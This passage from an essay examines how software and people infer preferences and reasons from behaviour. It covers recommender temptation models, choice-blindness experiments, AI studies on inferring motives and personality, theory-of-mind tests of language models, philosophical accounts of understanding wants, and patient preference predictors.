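where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight they give to enrichment. Anwar and colleagues assume that people give enrichment more weight when they rate an item than when they choose it. If Nadia keeps choosing videos that she rates poorly, the model infers that these videos are tempting but not enriching.

It does not follow that a service should recommend whatever is most enriching. One of the researchers once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of nearly four hours, from a DVD rental service and returned it unwatched four months later. They finally watched it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do. A recommender therefore has to consider whether the user will choose the item and what the user would do otherwise:

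expected enrichment = P(chosen) × enrichment of the item + P(not chosen) × enrichment of the alternative

For example, suppose Nadia has a 10 percent chance of watching a serious documentary with an enrichment of 9, and a 70 percent chance of watching a popular science show with an enrichment of 6. If she would otherwise scroll through posts with an enrichment of 2, the documentary gives an expected enrichment of 2.7 and the show 4.8, so the service should suggest the show. If she would otherwise study for an exam, with an enrichment of 8, the documentary gives 8.1 and the show 6.6. The service should then suggest the documentary, because she will probably ignore it and study.

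In simulations, this method gave users more enrichment than ranking by ratings or clicks did. But the simulated users behaved as the model assumes. A second test used real ratings from MovieLens, though the researchers had to generate the recommendations and assume that temptation did not affect the ratings. Neither test shows how well the method would work for people using a real service.

A person may also reveal a temptation by acting against it in advance, as Nadia did when she bought small bags. Milli analysed an economic model in which someone first decides which options will be available and later chooses among them under temptation. Software that treats such a person as simply rational cannot recover what they preferred before the temptation arose. Software can infer this earlier preference from choices between menus, such as a cupboard with large bags and one without, provided the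 person foresees the temptation. The number of comparisons needed grows roughly with the square of the number of items.

The pantry therefore went wrong partly because it didn't use all the relevant behaviour. But even a record of Nadia's shopping needs interpretation. Milli's method assumes that people are rational when they choose the menu. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this sort of assumption about the planner is unavoidable.

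### Is the reflective self the true one?

These methods treat a person's more considered choices as a better guide to what the person wants. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise a similar practice in economics. Many behavioural economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct the preferences people would have acted on if they had reasoned correctly. According to Infante and colleagues, these economists picture a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The economists explain how the shell distorts the agent's choices, but only assume that the agent exists.

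In one experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug typically wanted $7.12 to give it up, while students who could choose between a mug and money typically valued the mug at only $3.12. Both groups could go home with either a mug or money, so this difference seems irrational. But we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low, and the students may not have a correct price for the mug at all.

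Another experiment raises a problem for trusting choices made in advance. Workers chose a snack, such as an apple or a Mars bar, to receive a week later. They were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, than if they chose after lunch. This was true even when the snack would arrive at the same time of day. So although they were choosing a week ahead, their choices depended on how they felt when they made them. Infante and colleagues note that this inconsistency does not show whether the apple or the Mars bar is the more rational choice.

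They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as when several companies sell the same electricity and a household picks a more expensive tariff because it misunderstood the prices. Prices rank the tariffs independently of anyone's state of mind, much as the rulebook provides a standard for umpires' decisions, but there is no comparable way to rank apples and Mars bars.

Hausman defended the practice with the example of a woman who cares about her health, knows that sugar binges are bad for it, and regrets each one. He argued that we can conclude she would choose fruit over cake if she were fully rational, without supposing a second person inside her. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) replied in *‘On the Econ within’* that his example makes sense only if we suppose an inner rational agent, though they acknowledged that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they had criticised.

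Hausman's argument is convincing when a person's other attitudes agree with each other. Nadia bought small bags before she had the pantry, and she is unhappy about how much she eats now, so we can tell that she wants to eat fewer crisps without a theory of her true self. The argument is much less helpful for someone who regrets eating cake one day and regrets refusing it the next.

Kleinberg and colleagues note that automatic responses can be better than deliberate ones in familiar situations, where people have had plenty of practice. They define preferences as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously, and concede in a footnote that "we cannot ever hope to measure true preferences". Agan and colleagues make the same concession.

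The evidence from Facebook and Twitter shows that clicks and considered answers sometimes diverge. A platform can measure this divergence without knowing which is closer to what people want. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that even a partial correction is useful, as it was when search engines began to allow for position bias. The pantry, for example, could treat the empty bags as evidence that Nadia either loves crisps or cannot resist them, and not order larger bags until it has some way to tell which.

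## Can a system find out why people choose as they do?

The smart pantry could ask Nadia why she finishes every bag of crisps, or it could infer her reason from the rest of her behaviour. Asking is often simplest. If a waiter asks why she ordered green tea, she can tell him that she wants to sleep that night, which he couldn't learn from the café's sales data. But people can be sincerely mistaken about their reasons.

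### Asking people

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was of the best quality. The four pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

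Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often cannot observe the process behind their own choices. When asked for a reason, they name something that could plausibly have led to the choice, such as the knit of the stockings. Outsiders who hear about a situation often name the same reasons as the people in it, which suggests that those people may be guessing too. This is more of a problem for questions about why people choose than for questions about what they like. Meta's surveys ask viewers whether a video matched their interests, and a viewer can answer correctly without knowing what made her watch it.

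Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed in 2005 that people will explain choices they did not make. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the person had chosen it. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed one, they usually gave a reason, and some praised features, such as earrings, that only the rejected woman had. The researchers call this choice blindness. In a later study, people who had accepted a swap became more likely to pick the face they had first rejected when they saw the pair again, so a false account of one choice can influence the next.

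Other psychologists have questioned how much these experiments show. Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that the shoppers may have looked at the stockings from left to right and kept the latest pair whenever it seemed no worse than the one before. Position would then have affected only the order in which they looked, so asking them about position would not have revealed how they decided. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with faces in 2013, but for some choices an interviewer first helped participants recall in detail how they had made them. Participants detected 80 percent of the swaps for those choices. Both experiments also used trivial choices between similar options. Nadia thought about her sleep before she ordered, so she is better able to explain her choice of tea than a shopper is to explain a preference between identical stockings.

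### What people said about AI writing help

An AI assistant that offers to draft emails has to predict when people will want its help. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) studied 50 people who regularly handle email at work. Participants read pairs of short scenarios, each describing an email that needed a reply, and chose the one for which they would rather have an AI draft. Each person made 15 choices, for a total of 750 across the study.

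The 16 scenarios covered every combination of four features. The email was urgent or not, the reply took a lot of effort or a little, the sender was important or less so, and the request was routine or new. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could tell which ones predicted people's choices. They used the Bradley-Terry model to give each scenario a score, then correlated the scores with each feature. Afterwards they asked participants to rank the four features by importance.

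| Feature | Correlation with the scenario's score | Weight based on what people said | Weight based on their choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | About 0 | 40% | 0% |
| High effort | 0.597 | 30% | 55% |
| Important sender | 0.244 | 20% | 22.5% |
| Routine request | 0.244 | 10% | 22.5% |

Only the correlation for effort was statistically significant. The last two columns show the weights used in simple rules for predicting choices. Suppose Nadia has an urgent email that needs one line and a long project plan that can wait until next week, but are otherwise alike. The rule based on what people said predicts that she wants help with the email, because it gives urgency a weight of 40 and effort a weight of 30. The rule based on choices predicts that she wants help with the plan.

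The rule based on what people said was right 57.7 percent of the time. Giving all four features equal weight did slightly better, at 58.9 percent, and the rule based on choices reached 61.3 percent. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 55.2 percent, so none of the rules predicted individual choices well. The best machine-learning model did no better, at 60.5 percent. The 61.3 percent figure is probably too high, because the researchers tested that rule on the same choices they used to set its weights.

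Lai and colleagues overstate the result when they describe it as a complete inversion of people's preferences. Participants ranked urgency 2.06 on average and effort 2.18, so they considered the two almost equally important. A correlation of zero could also result from opposite effects cancelling out. Urgent scenarios averaged a score of 0.48 when the request was routine and 0.24 when it was new, perhaps because people trust an AI with familiar replies but not with a delicate one in a hurry. With only 16 scenarios, this difference could be due to chance.

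People's explanations seem to depend on when they are asked. When participants explained each choice as they made it, 20 percent of their explanations mentioned urgency, compared with 66 percent when they looked back at the end. Lai and colleagues suggest that stressful emails are easier to remember, and that wanting to meet a deadline sounds more professional than wanting to avoid effort. Nisbett and Wilson's account would also fit, since most outsiders would probably guess that people want help when they are in a hurry.

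### From screenshots to motives

If people's explanations are unreliable, software might look for reasons in their behaviour instead. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that infers motives from several days of screenshots of someone's computer. A language model first turns the screenshots into factual observations. It then groups observations that conflict with each other or show a recurring pattern, and writes an "insight" about the motive behind each group. Finally, it compares the insights from different days and writes more general ones.

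| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Observation | Amy asks ChatGPT to make her text more theoretical, then complains that the result is pretentious |
| Another observation in the same group | She keeps adjusting ChatGPT's wording to match her own tone |
| Insight | She wants to write faster with AI, but this conflicts with her strong personal voice |
| Insight about several insights | She wants to show theoretical sophistication but worries about seeming inaccessible |

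The groups can overlap, which is why the researchers call the structure a lattice. For example, someone who juggles administrative tasks may be taking on too much, if she has also volunteered for extra duties, or putting off important work, if she has left some unfinished. The model can keep both interpretations. This flexibility helps it connect very different activities, but it also lets one observation support explanations that have little in common. The instructions require at least three insights from each set of observations, so the model will report motives even for an uneventful day.

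Nine people, nearly all of them computer science students, let the software record their screens for at least four days. They then gave 174 ratings of statements about themselves. Half the statements were insights, and half came from an earlier system that mostly records facts. A typical fact was that a participant used a particular timer website when working. An insight about the same person was that her use of productivity tools showed she intended to work, but she did not always follow through.

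Participants rated the statements from −3 to 3 for depth, or whether a statement revealed something important about who they were. The insights averaged 1.17 and the factual statements −0.37. For accuracy, the insights averaged 1.30 and the factual statements 1.72.

The paper concludes that the insights are deeper "without sacrificing accuracy", but its statistics are less clear. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were really none, and researchers usually call a difference significant if its p-value is below 0.05. For accuracy, the p-value was 0.08 with a paired t-test, 0.09 with a model that allows for several ratings by the same person, and 0.04 with a Wilcoxon test, which uses the ranks of the differences. Whether the difference is significant therefore depends on the test. Even a clearly non-significant result would not show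 that the two kinds of statement were equally accurate, and the best estimate is that the insights were somewhat less accurate.

In a separate trial, the software used its insights to suggest what an AI agent could do for 12 other people. It had inferred that one student, who was writing a project report, switched between websites to cope with difficult work, and did so more when she felt uncertain. It proposed dividing the report into small tasks with scheduled breaks. An agent given only information about the task proposed an outline of the report. Participants rated 140 proposals from 1 to 7. Both kinds scored 4.87 for usefulness in the immediate task, but the proposals based on insights scored higher for addressing underlying needs, at 4.60 against 3.84. However, the descriptions of the proposals based on insights often mentioned the need they were meant to address, which may have raised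 that score.

Some of the insights were wrong or unfair. According to one, the time a participant spent cooking with friends was in tension with his research. He agreed that there was a tension, but not with the implication that it was a problem. Another participant was on spring break during the recording, so the software's description of her was not much like her usual self.

### Personalities inferred from shopping

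Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation*, inferred the personalities of 46 people from their browsing on Amazon. For each click, a language model listed the options on the page and suggested beliefs that would explain the choice. From these beliefs it wrote seven personas for the shopper, each describing a different type of person who might have behaved this way. It also had to consider whether the opposite trait would explain the evidence equally well.

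The researchers then combined the personas' scores for each trait:

final score = (Σ w × s + α × π) / (Σ w + α)

Here s is the score in one persona, w is the weight given to that persona, π is the published average for the population, and α increases as the evidence gets weaker. Suppose Nadia compares ten kettles before she buys one. One persona describes her as afraid of making a mistake and scores her 2 out of 5 for emotional stability. Another describes her as a relaxed bargain hunter and scores her 4. If each persona has a weight of 0.3, the population average is 3.1 and α is 1.4, her final score is 3.07. The method in effect treats her kettle shopping as almost no evidence of her emotional stability.

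The shoppers had rated themselves from 1 to 5 on five broad personality traits, so the researchers could calculate each method's average error.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Always predicting 3 | 1.022 |
| One persona | 0.945 |
| Published population averages | 0.836 |
| Seven personas combined | 0.762 |
| The average of these 46 people | 0.662 |

Predictions based on a single persona were less accurate than predictions that ignored the shopper and used published averages. According to Chen and colleagues, the model tended to fit ambiguous behaviour to a stereotype, such as by treating every careful shopper as an anxious introvert. Combining seven personas reduced this error, but predicting the group's average for everyone was more accurate still. Using that average in practice would require testing the group first, but the comparison shows that the personas did little to distinguish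 these shoppers from one another.

The method did worst on emotional stability, where its predictions tended to go in the wrong direction. For conscientiousness, the predictions were reasonable on average but too similar to one another, a problem digital twins also have. Across all five traits, the correlation between predicted and self-reported scores averaged 0.10, and the data are compatible with no correlation.

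### A convincing story can be false

Participants in the study of behaviour latticing were often impressed by the insights, and one compared reading them to "looking at a mirror and finally understanding". Such reactions are weak evidence that an insight is true. In 1949 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students a personality test, then gave them all the same character description as if it were their individual result. The students rated its accuracy 4.3 out of 5 on average.

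One insight from Zhao and colleagues was that a participant acted decisively when helping others but avoided decisions about her own career. Many doctoral students would probably say the same of themselves. The study compared two kinds of statement about the same person, so it cannot show how much of the agreement came from statements that fit nearly everyone. A simple check would be to mix in insights about other participants and see whether people rate their own more highly.

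Users who reject an insight may be wrong too. If Nadia denies that she shops out of anxiety, she may know herself better than the software does, or she may be like the shoppers who denied that position affected their choice. The personality scores in the Amazon study also came from shoppers' self-reports, although it is easier to describe your general habits than to identify the cause of a single choice.

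An explanation can fit a recorded choice and still be false. In *Mirroring Users*, Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025) had language models write accounts of how a user might have reached a decision, including the time, who the user was with and the user's mood. They used the accounts that matched the recorded choice to train smaller models that simulate users. They acknowledge that the records usually lack information about the user's surroundings and state of mind, so the language model has to invent these details. Such an account can be useful for training even if it is false, like the descriptions of shoppers that Zhu and colleagues kept because they improved predictions.

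A persona can likewise improve predictions without describing the person correctly. A language model predicted shoppers' exact next action 25.7 percent of the time with personas inferred from browsing, 19.1 percent with no persona, and 17.1 percent with personas based on interviews and questionnaires. Chen and colleagues warn against concluding that their personas capture people better than interviews do. The inferred personas described particular shopping decisions, which may simply have been a more convenient format for this task.

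### Do a model's guesses agree with each other?

A person who understands others can predict what they will do from their beliefs and desires, and infer their beliefs and desires from what they did. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind. If these predictions and inferences come from the same understanding, they should agree, and researchers can test whether they do without knowing what anyone really thinks.

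*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test of a language model that OpenAI released in 2024. In the test's stories, a man stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. The researchers went through all 243 combinations of what the containers held, what the man believed they held and which fruit he liked, and recorded how likely GPT-4o considered each action. Then they told the model what the man had done and asked what he liked or believed.

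To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the man thinks the box holds only apples and the basket only oranges. The model gives him a 90 percent chance of walking to the basket if he likes only oranges, 10 percent if he likes both, and 5 percent if he likes only apples. If these tastes are equally likely at the start and he walks to the basket, Bayes' rule gives an 86 percent chance that he likes only oranges (90/105). If the model then answers that he probably likes both, its answer contradicts these probabilities.

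GPT-4o's predictions of actions mostly resembled human judgements, but the desires and beliefs it inferred from actions were not consistent with those predictions. An earlier paper on the same test, *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks* (Muchovej, Lee and colleagues, 2025), reports no positive correlation between the desires and beliefs implied by the model's predictions and those it gave when asked. In an equivalent story about a film festival, with one film starting in 5 minutes and another in 90, the correlation was 0.57 for desires but only 0.03 for beliefs.

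The researchers also tried a more lenient check, in which they gave the model's inferred desires or beliefs back to it and tested whether it then predicted the action it had been asked to explain. In the film story it did so 81 to 89 percent of the time, but with only two possible actions, many wrong explanations would pass as well. The model's guesses about desires also changed with the subject. Its answers to equivalent questions about fruit and films had a correlation of just 0.18.

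Muchovej and colleagues tested only one model, and newer ones may be more consistent. Research on other models suggests that they fail partly because they don't apply a person's beliefs even after identifying them. *SimpleToM* (2024) is a set of short stories with questions about what a character knows, what the character will do next, and whether that behaviour is reasonable. A model might correctly state that Nadia thinks green tea contains no caffeine, then predict that she will avoid it in the evening because of the caffeine.

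In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026), the small model Llama-3.1-8B answered 99.4 percent of the questions about mental states correctly but only 28.9 percent of those about behaviour. Guessing between the two options would have scored 50 percent. Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised its score on behaviour to 63.2 percent. The model could evidently use this information to some extent, but often failed to without the reminder.

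Larger models can use predictions about others to choose their own actions. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had GPT-5 play a version of rock-paper-scissors against computer opponents, some of which tried to anticipate its moves. GPT-5 adjusted how many steps ahead it reasoned to suit each opponent and did better than human players. In a second game, where an employee may shirk and an employer may inspect, it did about as well as people. Both games have fixed rules and a known goal, so they do not test whether a model can discover what somebody wants. A model could also pass every test of consistency and still be wrong about a particular person.

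### Changing the reason and watching the choice

A more direct test is to change the supposed reason, keep everything else the same, and see whether the choice changes. The café could offer Nadia decaffeinated coffee. If she avoids coffee in the afternoon because it keeps her awake, she should be willing to order it. The man behind her, who dislikes the taste, should still order tea. Their past orders are identical, but the two explanations predict different choices when decaf is available.

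The email study applied this method to a group of people by varying urgency and effort separately. A similar experiment could test the personas inferred from shopping. If Nadia compares ten kettles because she is afraid of choosing the wrong one, free returns should make her compare fewer. If she enjoys hunting for bargains, free returns should make little difference. A system that writes several competing personas could look for cases where they predict different behaviour, and record its predictions before it sees what she does.

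Behaviour latticing already produces suggestions that could serve as experiments. The software inferred that the student switched websites more when her work felt uncertain. To test this, she could work from a list of small, clear tasks on randomly chosen days and without one on the others. If she switched just as often with the list as without it, the insight would probably be wrong, even if she thought it described her well. Zhao and colleagues asked participants to rate the suggestions but did not measure whether the participants' behaviour changed.

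Such tests can mislead when a person has more than one reason. Nadia may want to sleep and also like the taste of green tea. On a Friday, when she doesn't mind staying up, she might still order it for the taste, even though her wish to sleep would have been enough on other days. An observer would have to vary both reasons to find this out. It also takes many trials to learn about one person, and most people would not want an assistant that keeps rearranging their day to test theories about them. Some supposed reasons, such as a fear of failure, are hard to change.

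Experimental results are still behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to them too. But an experiment can help decide between plausible explanations, which is usually what an assistant needs.

Finally, an experiment of this kind identifies what causes a choice, which may not be the person's reason for it. Moving a pair of stockings to the right makes shoppers more likely to choose it, but none of them thinks that stockings are better for being on the right. Effort affected the choices about email, and some participants also mentioned it when explaining their choices, so it is much more likely to have been a reason. Asking people remains useful because an experiment can show that something affected a choice without showing whether the person saw it as a reason to choose that option.

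## What would a system have to do to count as understanding what someone wants?

A system that could question people and run experiments might collect a lot of evidence about their reasons. To judge whether it understood them, we would still need to know what understanding requires.

Suppose a man called Emil buys white carnations every Friday from a shop opposite a cemetery. Two models predict his purchases. The calendar model has learned from sales records when he and other regular customers buy flowers. The grave model also includes the fact that Emil puts the flowers on his mother's grave. Over a year, both models are right on 50 Fridays and wrong on the two when he is ill. Their predictions differ only when something changes.

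| Change | Calendar model's prediction | Grave model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The shop closes | He goes to the nearest other florist, as most customers do | He goes to a florist on his way to the cemetery |
| The price doubles | He buys half as often, like the average regular customer | He still buys flowers every week, but perhaps a smaller bunch |
| The city moves the grave to another cemetery | He comes to the shop on Friday as usual | He buys flowers near the new cemetery |

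When the shop closes, the calendar model may well be right, because other customers' behaviour can be a good guide to Emil's. Neither model can easily predict his response to the price. The grave model would also need information about how much the weekly visit matters to him and how much money he has, and neither follows from what the flowers are for. The calendar model cannot account for the move. It would adjust after a few weeks without a purchase, and if it then received data from the new shop, the two models would soon be equally accurate again.

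Most people would probably say that the grave model comes closer to understanding what Emil wants. Philosophers disagree about what the calendar model lacks.

### Wants as patterns in behaviour

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) described a method of prediction he called the intentional strategy. We treat a person as a rational agent and work out what they ought to believe, given what they have seen and heard, and what they ought to want. We then predict that they will act on those beliefs to get what they want. According to Dennett, anything whose behaviour this method reliably predicts across a wide variety of cases really has beliefs and desires, and having them is nothing more than being predictable in this way.

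If so, a system that could predict Emil in every situation by attributing wants to him would fully understand what he wants. Dennett explains why the prediction must work by attributing wants in his reply to Robert Nozick, who imagined Martians clever enough to predict people from physics alone. They could calculate a stockbroker's exact finger movements as he phones in an order for 500 shares. Dennett argues that they would still miss something real, because the broker could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market. Emil could likewise walk to the grave, take the bus or send his sister, but the calendar model contains nothing that connects these options.

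One objection to Dennett's method is that it attributes wants to too many things. We could predict a lectern perfectly by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett answers that we already knew the lectern would stay put, so attributing wants to it gives us no new predictive power. He does accept thermostats as a very simple case. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposes a stricter condition, that we may attribute wants only when doing so unifies episodes that otherwise have little in common. For example, Emil buys carnations, phones his sister on the Fridays when he is ill, and owns a rake although he has no garden. His wish to look after a grave explains all of this, while a thermostat's behaviour needs no such explanation.

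A more difficult objection is that two interpretations could predict equally well when only one seems to be true. Suppose we could interpret Emil's visits to the grave as acts of love or of guilt, and both interpretations correctly predicted everything he would ever do. There would still seem to be a fact about which was true. Dennett accepts that two interpretations can be equally good, and thinks there may then be no further fact to discover. But he thinks that for beings as complex as people, the chance of two radically different interpretations fitting equally well is negligible in practice. A simple thermostat's internal states could represent the water level in a tank as easily as the temperature of a room. If we gave it eyes, ears, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, far fewer interpretations would fit.

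This reply works well against strange interpretations, such as one in which Emil hates everything he chooses. Behaviour alone cannot rule those out, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved, but Dennett's method can, because it assumes that people mostly want what they ought to want. The reply is less convincing about love and guilt, because both are sensible motives and people can act from either for years without their behaviour showing which.

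### Knowing what depends on what

A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down does not cause one. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward argued that a good explanation lets us say what would have happened if things had been different. In related accounts, Stephen Grimm holds that understanding involves grasping how one thing depends on another, and Michael Strevens holds that it means grasping a correct explanation.

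In the calendar model, Friday is like the barometer. It predicts Emil's purchases, but if the cemetery started closing on Fridays, he would buy his flowers on another day. On this account, understanding comes in degrees. The calendar model can predict what Emil would do in a few hypothetical cases, such as when the shop shuts for a public holiday, because this has happened before. The grave model can predict more of them, and a model that also included his finances might get the price right.

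This account explains why accuracy on familiar cases is weak evidence of understanding, as with the flexible models that failed on new lotteries. But something can affect a choice without being a reason for it, like the position of the stockings. Suppose Emil buys a bigger bunch whenever the shop is playing slow music, and has never noticed. A model that includes the music will answer more what-if questions correctly but will be no better at identifying what he wants.

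A defender of the account can reply that we should ask more what-if questions, especially about Emil's beliefs. If he found out about the music, he might feel tricked and go back to his usual bunch. If he heard that his sister had already put fresh flowers on the grave, he might happily wait until the following week. Such answers help to distinguish the music's effect on him from his wish to put flowers on the grave. But the account is now more demanding, because the model must represent how things look to Emil as well as what affects him.

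### Seeing what the person saw in it

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. If we ask Emil why he is buying flowers, he can say that they are for his mother's grave. We can keep asking why until his answer shows what he finds good or worthwhile about putting flowers there. Anscombe imagined someone who says he wants a saucer of mud. If he cannot tell us what it is for or what attracts him to it, we do not understand him, even if we can predict that he will take it.

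Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that giving a person's reason for an action shows us what that person saw in it. By this standard, the grave model is incomplete because it includes the fact that Emil takes the flowers to the grave, but not what he sees in doing so. He may go because he misses his mother, or because he promised his father to look after the grave. If his father tells him he no longer has to go, Emil will carry on in the first case and may stop in the second.

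This account has a problem, because it is easy to make an action look sensible. Anyone can invent a story about why a man buys carnations, and the choice-blindness experiments showed that people will even explain choices they did not make. Davidson's theory guards against this by requiring that the reason someone acts on be the one that causes the action. He pointed out that someone can have a reason to do something and do it, but not for that reason. Emil may miss his mother but go to the shop because he likes the florist. We can test the story by seeing whether he still goes when the florist takes a Friday off.

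Seeing what someone saw in an action does not require sharing their reasons. An atheist can understand why a believer prays. Some actions also have no deep reason behind them. After twenty years, Emil may visit the grave without giving it much thought. Anscombe accepted "for no particular reason" as a possible answer to her question "Why?", and a system that always supplied a deeper reason would sometimes be inventing it.

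### A formal model of reasons

If someone asks why you became a teacher and not a banker, "because I preferred it" is not much of an answer. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, use this example to criticise the standard theory of choice, which starts with a ranking of whole options. In their model, a person sees each option as a bundle of properties, cares about only some of those properties, and chooses the option with the best bundle. The person sees option x in situation K as

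x_K = P(x, K) ∩ M(K)

P(x, K) is the set of properties that the option has in that situation, and M(K) is the set of properties that matter to the person there. The symbol ∩ means that only properties in both sets count. The person chooses x if

x_K ≥ y_K for every available option y

where ≥ is a ranking of bundles that stays the same in all situations.

The properties can include how an option relates to the others on offer. In Dietrich and List's example, Polite Pauline likes large fruit but, like Sen's dinner guest, avoids taking the last fruit of any kind. Offered two small apples and one big banana, she takes an apple, because she ranks {small, polite} above {big}. Weak-willed William would do the same, but if somebody adds a chocolate-covered pear to the bowl, the smell makes him forget his manners, so politeness drops out of M(K) and he takes the banana. A single ranking of property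 bundles explains both people's choices, which a fixed ranking of fruit cannot do for either of them.

The model can also make predictions about options a person has never encountered. Suppose Emil has twice chosen between two kinds of flowers, and a new shop sells only potted heather and tulips.

| Flowers | Last a week outdoors | Cost under €10 | What Emil did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnations | Yes | Yes | Chose them over roses |
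| Roses | No | No | – |
| Chrysanthemums | Yes | Yes | Chose them over lilies |
| Lilies | No | No | – |
| Potted heather | Yes | No | Has never had the choice |
| Tulips | No | Yes | Has never had the choice |

A bare ranking of Emil's preferences puts carnations above roses and chrysanthemums above lilies, but it doesn't predict whether he will buy heather or tulips. Dietrich and List's model predicts that he will buy the heather if he cares about how long the flowers last, and the tulips if he cares about the price. Either motive explains his past choices equally well.

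Dietrich and List therefore distinguish between more and less cautious predictions. Their most cautious rule applies only if the new options offer the same combinations of properties as some earlier choice. It makes no prediction here, because Emil has never chosen between expensive flowers that last and cheap ones that wilt. A bolder rule compares only the properties that supposedly matter to him, so it predicts heather or tulips, depending on the explanation. Dietrich and List prove that the bolder rule is accurate if the explanation of the old choices also holds for the new ones, but an analyst usually cannot be sure in advance that it does.

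They suggest choosing between explanations by leaving out properties that make no observable difference and preferring simpler accounts. They also suggest using evidence other than choices, such as what people say. People may be better at reporting which properties they care about than at identifying what made them care. William could probably tell us that he wanted a big fruit, even if he didn't know that the smell of chocolate had affected what he wanted.

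The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises a problem for models of this kind. If coffee comes in red cups and tea in blue ones, the colour of the cup predicts a coffee drinker's choice as well as the taste does, even though the colour isn't a reason for the choice. Serving coffee in a blue cup would separate the effects of colour and taste. But the formulas don't distinguish a reason from a property that merely accompanies it, so the analyst has to decide which properties are plausible. Dietrich and List acknowledge that this decision is crucial. If the list of properties included "being this option in this situation", the model could fit any set of choices without explaining any of them.

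The formulas also use options' actual properties, so to explain why Nadia orders green tea, an analyst would have to add a property such as "Nadia thinks it contains no caffeine".

### What would this patient have chosen?

Doctors and families face a similar problem when a patient cannot make decisions. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want artificial feeding to continue. In many countries, relatives are supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgement. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into a question about what the patient would have decided and an ethical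 claim that this decision is the right one.

Relatives are not very good at predicting which treatment a patient would choose. In 2006, David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler reviewed 16 studies in which patients said what they would choose in hypothetical situations and their surrogates, the people who would decide for them, predicted those choices. The surrogates were right 68 percent of the time. According to Earp and colleagues, surrogates do only slightly better than chance when it is unclear which treatment is medically better.

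In 2014, Annette Rid and Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that they wanted large surveys to collect people's characteristics, such as age, education and religion, along with their values, experiences and the treatments they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then estimate what a patient with similar characteristics would most likely choose. When Wendler, Rid and colleagues later surveyed patients, nearly 80 percent favoured using such a predictor if it made surrogates more accurate. Most of these wanted their family to receive the prediction and make the decision, and only 7 percent of all respondents wanted doctors to follow it even if the family objected.

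Sharadin (2018), in *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*, compares the proposal to a puzzle in law. A blue bus hits Jane's car, and one company operates 99 percent of the blue buses in her city. The bus very likely belonged to that company, yet most American courts would not hold the company liable on that evidence alone. Even a share of 99.9 percent would not be enough, because the courts require evidence about the particular bus.

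Sharadin then imagines that you have stated in writing that you do not want palliative care in certain circumstances, but your doctors provide it anyway because 99.94 percent of people with your characteristics want it. Nobody has proposed using a predictor this way, but it is surprisingly hard to say what would be wrong with it. People can be mistaken about their own preferences, so if the percentage is high enough, the statistics will be a better guide than your statement, and you could not complain that the doctors had made you less likely to get what you want.

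Many people will still feel that they have a complaint. This may be because people form and revise their preferences for reasons, and being an unmarried graduate in your thirties is not your reason for refusing treatment. The feeling may also be mistaken. Sharadin concludes only that anyone who is troubled by bare statistics in court should also be troubled by them in a hospital.

Defenders of the predictor, including Wendler, reply that it does not depend on any claim about patients' reasons. The region where people were born may help predict whether they want aggressive treatment at the end of life, even if it does not influence that preference. Defenders also point out that a court presumes the defendant is not liable unless the evidence overcomes that presumption. If neither treatment is medically better and the patient has left no instructions, there is often no such default, so there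 is less reason to exclude statistical evidence. The argument is strongest for patients with no family or friends, since there may be no other evidence of what they want. These are good reasons to use the predictor, but in giving them, defenders concede that it works like the calendar model.

Earp and colleagues, who include Rid and Wendler, proposed a personalised version in 2024. They would further train a language model on material by or about the patient, such as emails, medical records, questionnaires and choices in specially designed experiments. A predictor based on surveys might indicate that most young women like S would not want artificial feeding to continue, while the personalised one might indicate, from her own writing, that she would.

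Using a patient's own data answers the objection that the data are about other people. It only partly answers the objection about reasons, because much of that data, such as her shopping history, still records only behaviour. If S's purchases happened to predict her views on artificial feeding, the model could give the right answer without any information about why she held them. Her emails are more promising, since people often explain their reasons when they write to friends.

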